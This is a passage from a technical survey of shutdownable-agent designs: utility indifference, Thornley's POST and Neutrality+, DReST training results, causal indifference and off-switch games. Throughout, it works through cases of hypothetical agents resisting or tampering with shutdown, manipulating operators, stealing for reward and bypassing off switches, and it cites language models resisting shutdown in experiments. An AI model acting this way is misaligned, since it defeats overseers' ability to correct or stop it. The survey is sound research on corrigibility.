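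Even inertia fails to prevent tampering if the agent can toss a coin to decide how to tamper. The toss keeps the overall chance of a press at 0.5 and saves the electricity, so the agent gains 0.1 under every belief, and all three rules now rule out leaving the button alone. This weakness has been seen before in Holtman's simulated agent, which had a precise correction but still tampered when doing so raised production by 1%.

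An agent that isn't required to resist shutdown may still resist it, and this matters most when tampering means giving something up. Suppose an agent follows maximality and picks at random among the permitted options. Each morning it can give up 1 unit to cut that day's chance of a button press by 0.8. If it picks each option half the time, it has about one chance in a thousand of going ten days without resisting. So the agent isn't neutral, even though nothing requires it to resist.

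Inertia does better here, since the agent never gives anything up for a change it doesn't prefer. But it relies on a status quo that protects the button. Thornley points out that some choices may have no obvious status quo. Even where there is one, it may not protect the button. If a previous operator left a button-blocking device running, an agent with inertia may leave it in place. Inertia can also interfere with shutdown itself. Suppose that after a press, the shutdown utility of carrying on is −5, and the shutdown utility of stopping could be anything from −6 to 0. The agent does not prefer stopping, so if it counts carrying on as the status quo, it carries on.

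### When all the beliefs are wrong in the same direction

The gap protects the button only if the designers' reference value lies within the agent's range. Suppose the agent's beliefs put n between 8 and 10, and f is still 7. Cutting the chance of a press by 0.8 is then worth between 0.8 and 2.4, before subtracting any value lost by resisting. If that loss is less than 0.8, the agent prefers to resist, and none of the three rules permits it to leave the button alone. This holds whether n is really 7 and all the agent's beliefs are too high, or the designers set the correction too low.

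A wider belief set makes this less likely but lets the agent sacrifice more to tamper. In an earlier example, n ranged from 4 to 10 and s from −3 to 3, with every combination possible. A maxmin agent was neutral when f was 7. Under the unanimity rule, the same agent may sacrifice up to 4.8 to cut or raise the chance of a press by 0.8.

The belief-by-belief correction works better, if the designers can apply it. An agent that gives up 1 unit to resist is then 1 unit worse off under every belief, so it prefers to leave the button alone. The same holds for any loss from tampering, however small.

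### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's proposal removes the correction and builds the gap into what the agent wants. He calls each possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), if two things are true of it:

- It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories that have the same length.
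- It has no preference between any two trajectories that have different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He compares this to choosing an ice cream. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Adding raisins might make them choose pistachio. For a POST-agent, by contrast, no improvement to a long life, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

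This could be alarming if the agent saw resisting and allowing shutdown as leading to lives of different lengths, because it would then choose between them at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such a choice, because whatever it does, it gives some probability to both an early and a late shutdown. If it gave either a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets. So it chooses between lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) that cover the same lengths.

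Thornley derives a condition called Neutrality for these choices. Suppose X and Y give positive probability to all the same lengths. If the agent prefers X to Y given at least one length, and likes X at least as much as Y given every other length, it always chooses X. The proof assumes that an agent with no preference between several lotteries won't give anything up to shift probability among them. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally well won't bribe the owner to bias the spin.

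Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, the probability of an early shutdown is 0.9, and the agent makes 1 paperclip before an early shutdown or 3 before a late one. If it resists, it loses 1 paperclip but reduces the probability of an early shutdown to 0.1.

| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
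| Resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary expected-utility agent resists. The neutral agent allows shutdown, because it does better by allowing it whichever length it gets.

Neutrality doesn't help when each option is better at a different length, as when an agent can earn $1 now or $3 later. Thornley therefore extends it to Neutrality+. Let X_l be the lottery X given length l, and let u_l be the agent's expected utility for lotteries of that length. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, and

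Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where the sums run over those lengths, the agent always chooses X. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. The agent with the two ways of earning money adds $1 and $1 for taking the money now, and $0 and $3 for investing it, so it invests.

The designers also have to set how a unit of utility at one length compares with a unit at another, which they do by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable even gambles. By choosing these scales, they can make the agent act as though each length had any fixed probability they like.

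### What Neutrality+ assumes about beliefs

POST by itself assumes nothing about beliefs, because it compares complete lives and involves no uncertainty. Neutrality requires the agent to give every length a positive probability under each option, and to compare options given each length. Neutrality+ also requires the agent to have a single expected utility for each option given each length, which an agent with a belief set may lack, but it doesn't require a single probability for each length.

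We can test this on the running example by treating a press as a short life and no press as a long one, with equal scales. Neutrality+ then compares options by n + s and ignores q. If the agent gives up 1 unit up front to cut the chance of a press, both terms fall by 1, so the total falls by 2 whether n is 4 or 10. The agent therefore refuses under the unanimity rule, the maxmin rule and the optimist's rule. This result requires no correction term and no guess about which belief is true.

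The machine for which no fixed correction worked causes no trouble either. If it is heavy, n = 10 and s = 0, and if it is light, n = 4 and s = 6, so n + s is 10 in both cases. A maxmin agent has no reason to make a press uncertain, because changing the chance of a press doesn't protect the agent against anything.

The designers still need an estimate of q to choose the scales. Suppose one project yields 10 without a press and nothing after one, while another yields 6 either way. With equal scales the totals are 10 and 12, so the agent takes the second project, even if the chance of a press is only 1% and the first project's expected value is therefore 9.9. If a unit in a long life counts 99 times as much as one in a short life, the agent takes the first. A wrong estimate of q only makes the agent choose worse projects, whereas with a correction term it can make the agent tamper with its button.

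Neutrality+ fails when tampering changes what the agent expects given a particular length. In a case Thornley discusses, the paperclip agent believes that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful and so will make 10 paperclips. Allowing shutdown still gives it 1 or 3, and resisting now gives it 0 or 10. Neutrality doesn't apply, because each option is better at one length. With equal scales, Neutrality+ favours resisting, by a total of 10 to 4.

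Thornley expects such cases to be rare. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news, because it would suggest people are willing to let the agent continue. Surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. These effects should also fade as the agent learns how powerful it is, while the drawbacks of resisting remain.

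Ambiguity makes these replies less secure. Suppose the agent thinks it will make between 2 and 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. Resisting then has a total in that range, compared with 4 for allowing shutdown. A maxmin agent allows shutdown, an optimist resists, and an agent that follows the unanimity rule has no preference. The result depends on the agent's attitude to ambiguity, as it did with the correction term.

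Doubts about a rare shutdown can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, where the agent is 99% sure of its best guess, s could be anything from −5.03 to 5.03 when the chance of a press was 1%, but only from −0.20 to 0.20 when it was 50%. Neutrality+ ignores how rare a press is, so it gives these doubts their full weight. The lowest value of n + s rises from 1.97 to 6.80 as presses become common, so a maxmin agent would give up as much as 2.41 units to make them common. If the agent is equally unsure about every shutdown, however frequent, the range of s stays the same and the agent is neutral. A maxmin agent that uses the standard correction and judges its plan as a whole is instead neutral when the range of s narrows as presses become common, and resists when the range stays the same.

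The agent must also recognise the real shutdown signal. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a robot will still take care not to be hit by a car. His rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road, with an even chance of earning 4 or 0, or wait and earn 3. Its shutdown comes at the same time either way, so it compares expected earnings and waits. But an agent that mistakes the real shutdown switch for an ordinary power switch will guard against its use for the same reason the robot avoids cars.

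### Bets, theft and the cost of neutrality

Unlike an agent with the standard correction, a neutral agent cares what happens if it is shut down. The construction software described earlier gave n = 7 and s = −1,000, and a safer version gave n = 6.99 and s = 0. If the agent's utility counts the damage done after it stops, the first version totals −993 and the safer one 6.99, so the agent writes the safer one. It also refuses Audere's bet, which creates one paperclip if the shutdown button is not pressed and destroys a million if it is.

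Audere's proof still applies to an agent that leaves such options unranked. In the courier example, the two actions with an expected utility of 0.1 have totals of 1, and the two with an expected utility of 0.8 have totals of 0.8. The agent therefore takes the worse bet even when both bets give the same odds of a press, which violates the "sane pure bets" condition.

Ignoring the odds of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that earns money for its user. Working legally earns $1 at first and carries a 1% risk of early shutdown, while stealing earns $2 and carries a 99% risk. If the agent is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. On average, stealing earns the user about $3, compared with about $100 from working legally.

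Thorstad considers such losses a serious drawback of this approach to safety. In his example, an agent can press a button that extends its run so it can collect more coins. A POST-agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers vastly more coins. Thornley argues that this is not bad reasoning, because ignoring how your acts affect the odds is a mistake only if you prefer one result to the other, and a POST-agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

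This answer defends the agent's consistency, but the user still loses $97. Thornley's better argument is that the agent lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing and try again if that fails. How much this helps depends on how much harm the agent does before anyone stops it.

### Managing the news again

Neutrality+ does not stop an agent from managing the news. In Thornley's example, a coin toss determines how much the agent can earn at its third timestep. If the toss is bad, the agent earns nothing more and runs until the fourth timestep. If the toss is good, it probably gets shut down at the third, but earns another $3 if it survives. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss is good.

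| | Early shutdown (probability) | Late, after bad toss | Late, after good toss | Expected total given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2 (0.4) | $2 (0.5) | $5 (0.1) | $2.50 |
| Robot | $2 (0.1) | $2 (0.5) | $5 (0.4) | $3.33 |

The robot doesn't change earnings if shutdown is early, but it raises expected earnings by 83 cents if shutdown is late. The agent builds the robot if it is free. With equal scales, the robot isn't worth building if it costs more than about 42 cents, because the agent pays for it whether shutdown is early or late.

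Thornley thinks this is unlikely to cause serious trouble. Once the agent has seen the toss, it no longer wants to spend resources on resisting shutdown, so it can manage the news only by binding itself in advance. That takes resources, and designers can make it require more of them. The agent also has no reason to spend resources on secrecy merely to avoid being shut down, so people may notice what it is building. If it could bind itself secretly and with few resources, Thornley expects that it would usually arrange to shut itself down after all but the best news, which he regards as fairly harmless.

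Having a set of beliefs does not stop an agent from building a cheap robot. If its beliefs put the chance of a good toss anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot still raises expected earnings given a late shutdown under every one of them. An agent that follows the unanimity rule therefore builds the robot if it is free. A maxmin agent would pay only about 18 cents for it, because in the agent's worst case a good toss is unlikely and the robot has less to protect.

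The agent also still has an incentive to get the arm that presses the button whenever a project fails. The arm raises n from 7 to 10 and leaves s at 0, so a neutral agent with equal scales would give up as much as 1.5 to get it, and an agent with the standard correction would give up as much as 3.

### Losing trades and closing gaps

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent with n from 4 to 10 and f = 7 follows the unanimity rule and picks at random among unranked options. It gives up 1 unit to cut the chance of a press from 0.9 to 0.1. Then, before anyone presses the button, it gives up another unit to raise the chance back to 0.9. Each trade is permissible because it gains up to 1.4 units under some belief. But after both trades, the chance of a press is back where it started and the agent has lost 2 units,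 which is a loss under every belief.

An agent might notice this danger and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, a policy known as resolute choice. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices determine present ones. Thornley argues that this hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs to know that an agent can be trained to choose this way.

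Resolute choice is less reassuring when the agent has just paid to make a press unlikely. To avoid a certain loss, it must then refuse to pay to make a press likely again. Its first choice was random, but from then on it acts as though it preferred a low chance of a press. As such choices accumulate, it acts as though it ranks more of the options it had left unranked, and some of those rankings will favour resistance. The agent could plan never to pay for either change, but the unanimity rule doesn't rank that plan above paying once to resist.

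Thornley's agent avoids this difficulty because it refuses the first payment. If its beliefs are precise, it also has no gaps to close in deployment, since Neutrality+ ranks all lotteries that cover the same lengths. The gaps in POST matter during training and explain why the agent ignores the probabilities of the lengths. If the agent has a set of beliefs and follows the unanimity rule, it again leaves some pairs of projects unranked, but it still won't pay merely to change q.

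A different series of trades does threaten the neutral agent. The agent can prefer X to Y and yet prefer an even chance of Y or Z to an even chance of X or Z, which violates the independence axiom. To avoid exploitation, it might rewrite its preferences to favour Y, which might involve resisting shutdown. Thornley answers that this would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that the method requiring the fewest resources would probably be easy for people to notice. This practical defence would weaken if self-modification came to require few resources.

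### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward designed to teach POST, called DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and k is the number of available lengths. The variable a is the number of times it has already chosen that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

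Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two run lengths. If the agent chose the short run in the first two rounds, a perfect short run in the third earns 0.9 and a perfect long run earns 1.11. The agent would earn more by varying the length, but it cannot remember which length it has chosen less often, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that an agent that maximizes expected reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as it can at each. They tested the method on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small grid of squares containing coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown.

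Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 whose designs did not appear in training, even rotated or reflected. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

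The latest figures come from an October 2026 update, *Towards shutdownable agents*. With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time, so the agents' choices were random but uneven. On new gridworlds, the first group was also 11% and 17% more useful than the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept these agents from learning the training gridworlds too closely.

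The first results for language models were less reliable. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported a neutrality score of 0.96 for a fine-tuned model, but a later review found that part of the effect came from the order of the answer options. The team repeated the experiment with four larger models, this time shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task and asked the model to choose when it would be shut down and, usually, how well it would do the work. The table shows results on 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task.

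| Model | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.993 |

These results bear on the small-bonus test. In one test prompt, the best work before an early shutdown scores 3 and the best before a late one scores 6. A model that was merely indifferent about when it was shut down would always take the 6. Models that choose at random despite such differences behave as though they had a gap in their preferences.

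The more important test was whether the models would accept lower scores to change the odds of an early shutdown, a kind of choice they had not been trained on. In one prompt, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work that would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work that would score 9. It could write a script to manage its own running time, which would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25% but lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent does not write it.

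Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST lowered the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points across the four models. In a follow-up test where doing so brought only a small gain, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. The effect of training on choices between certain outcomes therefore carried over to choices between gambles, though Neutrality requires an agent never to make such a sacrifice. A prompt that gives the chances as 65% and 35% also leaves no ambiguity about the probabilities, so these results don't show how a trained model would behave if it had to work with a range of probabilities.

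## Do designs that need no compensation cope better with imprecise beliefs?

Some designs that need no compensation cope better with imprecise beliefs, provided the agent's model of the world is roughly right. An agent that considers what would happen if something outside its control set the shutdown button can be neutral about the chance of a press, whatever its attitude to ambiguity. An agent that treats a press as evidence of what people want will defer to a perfectly rational person, however imprecise its beliefs. But a rule that puts obedience before everything else can turn a tiny doubt into an overriding reason to prevent a press, and a badly mistaken model can make any of these designs fail. The calculations with belief sets are new applications of published definitions.

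### Fixed weights

A designer can make an agent ignore q, the probability of a press, by replacing it with a constant. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that always gives the running branch a weight of 0.75 and the shutdown branch a weight of 0.25. In the notation used here, it values an action at

0.75 × n + 0.25 × s.

When n = 7 and s = 0, the formula gives 5.25 for every q, so the agent won't give anything up just to change q. Thornley's neutral agent uses the same formula with equal weights.

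The agent can still manage the news, because n is what it expects given no press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The running branch then contains no impact, and the agent acts as though it had cut the chance of impact to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

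In the running example, an arm that presses the button whenever the project fails raises the agent's valuation from 5.25 to 7.5. If the project's chance of success could be anything from 0.4 to 1, a maxmin agent gains twice as much, because its valuation rises from 3 to 7.5.

Arbital also describes an attempt by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor to make the weights realistic. The agent looks for an action that is still best once the weights are set to the chance of a press that it produces. In a simple version, there may be no such action. If the weight on the shutdown branch starts at 10%, the agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, which makes a press 99% likely. With a weight of 99%, it does better to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely, and the search repeats.

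### Causal indifference

Causal indifference keeps the fixed weights but changes what the agent averages over. *Human Control* gives its objective as

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

Here R_N is the normal utility, R_S is the shutdown utility, and H is the instruction, with 1 for "continue" and 0 for "shut down". The "do" means that something outside the agent's control sets the instruction in each case. We write n′ and s′ for the two expected values, so the agent maximises n′ + s′.

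The arm is now useless. If something from outside keeps the button unpressed, the arm can't press it, and the project still has a 0.7 chance of success. So n′ is 7 with or without the arm. The agent also has a reason to prepare for shutdown, because s′ counts as much as n′.

The objective doesn't include q, so changing q alone has no effect on n′ + s′ under any belief. The agent therefore won't give anything up just to change q, whatever its attitude to ambiguity.

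Causal indifference also copes well with rare shutdowns. In the earlier example, the agent trusted its best guess about 9,900 of 10,000 futures but was far less sure about shutdown, because few futures contained a press. A causally indifferent agent instead considers what a press would do in all 10,000. Shutdown is worth 0 on average in the futures it trusts and at worst −10 in the other 100, so s′ can't be lower than −0.10, whereas s could be as low as −5.03. In the worst case, the agent's objective is

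0.99 × (7 + 0) + 0.01 × (0 − 10) = 6.83,

whether presses are common, rare or impossible. Thornley's neutral agent would have given up as much as 2.41 units to make presses common.

### What the causal model can get wrong

These results rely on a causal model, and data about past presses may fit several. Suppose the project has failed whenever somebody pressed the button and succeeded whenever nobody did. The programmers may press the button when they see the project failing, in which case n′ = 7, or pressing the button may make the project fail, in which case n′ = 10. If the agent could switch to a project that is certain to yield 8 if nobody presses the button, it should switch under the first explanation but not the second. A maxmin agent that takes both explanations seriously switches, and an optimist keeps the original project. Choosing wrongly loses some value, but it doesn't give the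 agent a reason to tamper with the button.

A correct causal model can cause worse problems, as Jessica Taylor explained in a 2016 post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. She imagines a hidden mechanism that very occasionally jams the button or presses it by itself. A causally indifferent agent acts as though only those rare cases mattered, and in those cases whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on what people want.

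This makes the agent accept bad bets. Suppose people want to press the button with probability 0.9, and the button always works. The agent is offered a bet that applies only if the button stays unpressed, in which case it wins 1 if people wanted to press the button and loses 1 if they didn't. The agent can never win, because the button stays unpressed only when people don't want to press it. But the agent values the bet as if something outside had held the button unpressed. People would then still want to press it with probability 0.9, so the agent values the bet at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

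Taylor's other problem is more dangerous. If people try to press the button and it fails, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. Suppose these attempts would reduce the value of the project by 5. If people try to press the button with probability 0.9, n′ is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. The agent can raise n′ to 6.5 by manipulating people so that the probability falls to 0.1, and it would give up almost 2 units up front to manipulate them.

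The agent is neutral about the button but not about people's wish to press it, so its attitude to ambiguity matters again. If a maxmin agent thinks that a failed press could reduce the project's value by anything from 0 to 5, it plans for a loss of 5 and manipulates people. An optimistic agent with the same beliefs assumes that people would give up and the loss would be 0, so it leaves them alone.

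Proposition 17 of *Human Control* guarantees that a causally indifferent agent can be shut down safely, but it assumes that the agent will leave people able to judge when to ask for a shutdown. The paper gives an example where this assumption fails. An operator wants the system shut down half the time, but a manipulated operator may not ask. If the agent gains anything from manipulating the operator, it does so under both causal indifference and the standard correction. The operator's expected utility is then −¼, so shutting the system down would have been better.

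### Putting obedience first

Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction priority over the task. They require that an agent's preferences about its task not depend on its preferences about shutdown, or the other way round. With a finite set of options, the agent's utility is then the sum of a task part and a shutdown part. They prove that such an agent can always obey both "shut down" and "carry on" only if the shutdown part depends on the instruction, for example by adding a bonus for obeying whichever instruction people give.

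The bonus for obeying must be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If disobeying gains the agent 7 units on one task, a bonus of 10 is enough, but with two such tasks the agent gains 14 and disobeys. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options infinitely good, so the agent could not choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic utility, under which the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

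They warn that an agent may not learn this order from examples of people's preferences. If the examples leave out the instruction, the agent learns which option people preferred more often, shutting down or carrying on, and always prefers that one. They also cite Schlatter's experiment with language models, in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

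If the agent is certain which options obey the instruction, ambiguity about its task does no harm. The project could be worth 4 or 10, and no attitude to ambiguity would let it outweigh obedience. The difficulty begins when the agent isn't certain. The natural extension is to rank options first by the probability of obeying. Suppose the agent can always carry on when told to, but a shutdown works properly only 99.9% of the time. Its probability of obeying is

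(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.999 = 1 − 0.001q.

Reducing q raises the probability that the agent obeys, and no loss on the project can outweigh that improvement. The agent would therefore sacrifice its whole project to cut q from 0.9 to 0.1, even though this raises the probability by only 0.0008.

When an agent believes that shutdown works with a probability somewhere between 0.99 and 1, its behavior depends on how it handles that range. A maxmin agent plans for 0.99 and will do almost anything to prevent a press. An optimist plans for 1, so its options tie on obedience and it chooses the one that is best for the project. It then behaves like an agent with no correction, and would give up as much as 5.6 units to cut q from 0.9 to 0.1. If a maxmin agent is certain that it can shut down but doubts that it can carry on reliably, it seeks shutdown instead.

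Benavoli and colleagues avoid this problem because people give the instruction before the agent acts. Designers could likewise apply the priority only after an instruction arrives, but the agent would still need another reason not to influence which instruction it receives.

Ambiguity can also weaken the priority after a press. Suppose the agent puts the probability that somebody has pressed the button between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case, stopping has a 0.4 chance of being the right response, and so does carrying on. The two options tie, so a maxmin agent carries on for the sake of the project. If the range were 0.41 to 0.6, the agent would stop.

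### Constraints that must hold for certain

*Human Control* also proposes a new algorithm, in which the agent pursues its task only within fixed limits. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet three constraints:

- The human overseer is certain to request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse for them than shutting down.
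- The agent is certain to shut down if something from outside sets the instruction to "shut down".
- Shutting down does not harm the overseer on average.

If any policy meets these constraints, the algorithm finds the best one, and the overseer's expected utility is at least zero.

A requirement of certainty is robust to some kinds of ambiguity. With finitely many possible futures, an event is certain if it happens in every future that has a positive probability, however small. So if all the agent's beliefs give positive probability to the same futures, the same policies are certain to obey under each belief. The constraint on the overseer's requests is more sensitive, because continuing may be worse under some beliefs and not under others. But this constraint allows unnecessary requests, so an overseer can meet it under every belief by requesting a shutdown whenever continuing is worse under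 at least one of them.

A belief set that allows more futures can leave the agent with no acceptable policy. Suppose again that anything could happen in 100 of the 10,000 futures, including a failure to shut down. A policy that always obeys under the best guess then has only a 0.99 chance of obeying in the worst case, so even shutting down immediately fails the test. Shutdown can also fail the requirement that it be harmless. If it is worth 0 to the overseer under the best guess but could be worth −10 in those 100 futures, its lowest expected value is −0.10.

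Designers could accept a lower standard, such as a 0.98 chance of obeying in the worst case. A policy with a 0.995 chance under the best guess would pass, because 0.99 × 0.995 is about 0.985. But the agent could then install a shutdown circuit that fails once in 200 presses if that saved it 0.01 units. *Human Control* requires certainty because, if an agent might disobey even occasionally, there is some set of human values under which people would be better off shutting it down.

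The algorithm also depends on knowing what is good for the overseer. The paper acknowledges that designers who knew this exactly could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. If the agent's model omits the futures in which shutdown fails, a dangerous policy can satisfy every constraint.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot has a reason to accept shutdown because it tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what the person values. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

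Suppose the plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to the person and is otherwise worth −5. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

A rational person who knows the plan's value allows it if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the person decided at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting, because a press of the off switch is useful to it only as a sign that the plan is bad.

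Waiting for a rational person to decide is the robot's best option whatever it believes about its plan. If the plan is good, waiting yields 10, the same as acting. If it is bad, waiting yields 0, the same as switching off, while acting yields −5. No alternative does better in either case, so none can do better on average. If the chance that the plan is good could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, waiting is worth between 3 and 9 and acting between −0.5 and 8.5. Maxmin agents, optimists and agents that average their beliefs all wait. The designer therefore doesn't have to compute a correction, and doubt about the plan can't make the robot resist.

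### When people make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 5 = 6 − 8e.

If e is 0.2, waiting is worth 4.4 and the robot waits, but if e is above 0.25, it acts without asking. The table shows what happens when the robot is unsure about e, about the plan's chance of being good, or about both.

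| Chance the plan is good | Error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Worst case only | Best case only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.4 | Waits | Waits |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 | 4 | 2.8 to 6 | Acts | Waits |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 8.5 | 1.7 to 7.1 | Waits | Acts |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.5 to 8.5 | 0.4 to 9 | Waits | Waits |

A maxmin robot defers when it mainly doubts its own plan and takes over when it mainly doubts the person. Similarly, the maxmin agent with a correction term sought or resisted shutdown depending on which branch it knew less about.

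Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and a robot with a single normal distribution for the plan's value. They find that the robot's incentive to wait is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of an override).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate. The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises. An override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The robot is most willing to wait when it is very uncertain and the person responds strongly to a plan's value. The paper suggests future work on finding robot policies that are robust to a whole class of human behaviour. This needs care, because the maxmin rule is an obvious candidate for such a policy, and in the second row of the table it makes the robot act without asking.

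Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They prove that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. If e₁ is the chance of rejecting a good plan and e₂ the chance of allowing a bad one, waiting is worth 6 − 6e₁ − 2e₂ in the example, so an increase in e₁ lowers the value of waiting three times as much as an equal increase in e₂. If e₂ could be as high as 0.4, a maxmin robot waits only if it is sure that e₁ is at most 0.2.

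When the robot is confident in its plan, it needs much stronger assurance that the human's answers are reliable. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better not to ask. A maxmin assistant that can't rule out a 2% chance of a misleading answer would book the hotel without asking.

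*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers agents that regard their goals and competence as settled and so see no value in human correction. In its example, a robot is certain that its plan is worth 10. It values waiting for a human at 10(1 − e), where e is the chance that the human makes an error, so it acts without asking whenever e is above zero. Clark says deference requires genuine uncertainty, well-calibrated beliefs and a sufficiently rational human.

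### Asking and obeying

Neth also warns that agents with imprecise beliefs may avoid learning what people want. A robot may have a reason to avoid hearing a person's answer if it can then decide for itself what to do. If the answer takes effect automatically, the robot's only reason not to ask is that the person might be wrong.

Suppose the plan has a 0.6 chance of being good, e lies between 0 and 0.4, and the robot can decide after hearing the answer. If the person says no, the plan's expected value ranges from −5 to 2.5, so a maxmin robot stops. But before the robot asks, asking and obeying is worth only 2.8 in the worst case, while acting immediately is worth 4, so it would give up as much as 1.2 to avoid hearing the answer.

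A robot certain that e is 0.4 has no objection to asking, because it will ignore a refusal. After the person says no, it still values the plan at 2.5 and goes ahead. Ambiguity therefore makes the robot in this example less willing to ask but more willing to obey. Designers could use this by ensuring that the robot can't act until somebody has answered.

The robot must also estimate e, and it may misread people's behaviour. Someone torn between a cheap hotel and a comfortable one might choose differently on different days if forced to pick. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot would interpret such choices as errors, even if the person is fully rational. When they let people say that two options are incomparable, deferring to a rational person is again never worse than the alternatives.

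*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) first showed why the robot needs to represent its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with an error-prone person, a robot that used only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Rationality isn't enough if the person lacks information. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a robot helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether its code is old or modern. Each possibility is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

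| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the person can't tell which kind of code it has and does best to allow it only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best plan is for the robot to run old code immediately and wait only when the code is modern, which is worth 1.75. So the robot sometimes bypasses the off switch even though the person is rational and both want the same thing.

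Ambiguity about the operating system doesn't restore deference. If version 1.0 has probability v, always waiting is worth 2 − 2v and the mixed plan is worth 2 − 0.5v. The mixed plan is better for every v above zero, so an agent with any of the attitudes considered here prefers it. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer if the person already knows everything relevant that the robot has observed. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the robot defer less.

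### When the robot has the wrong goal

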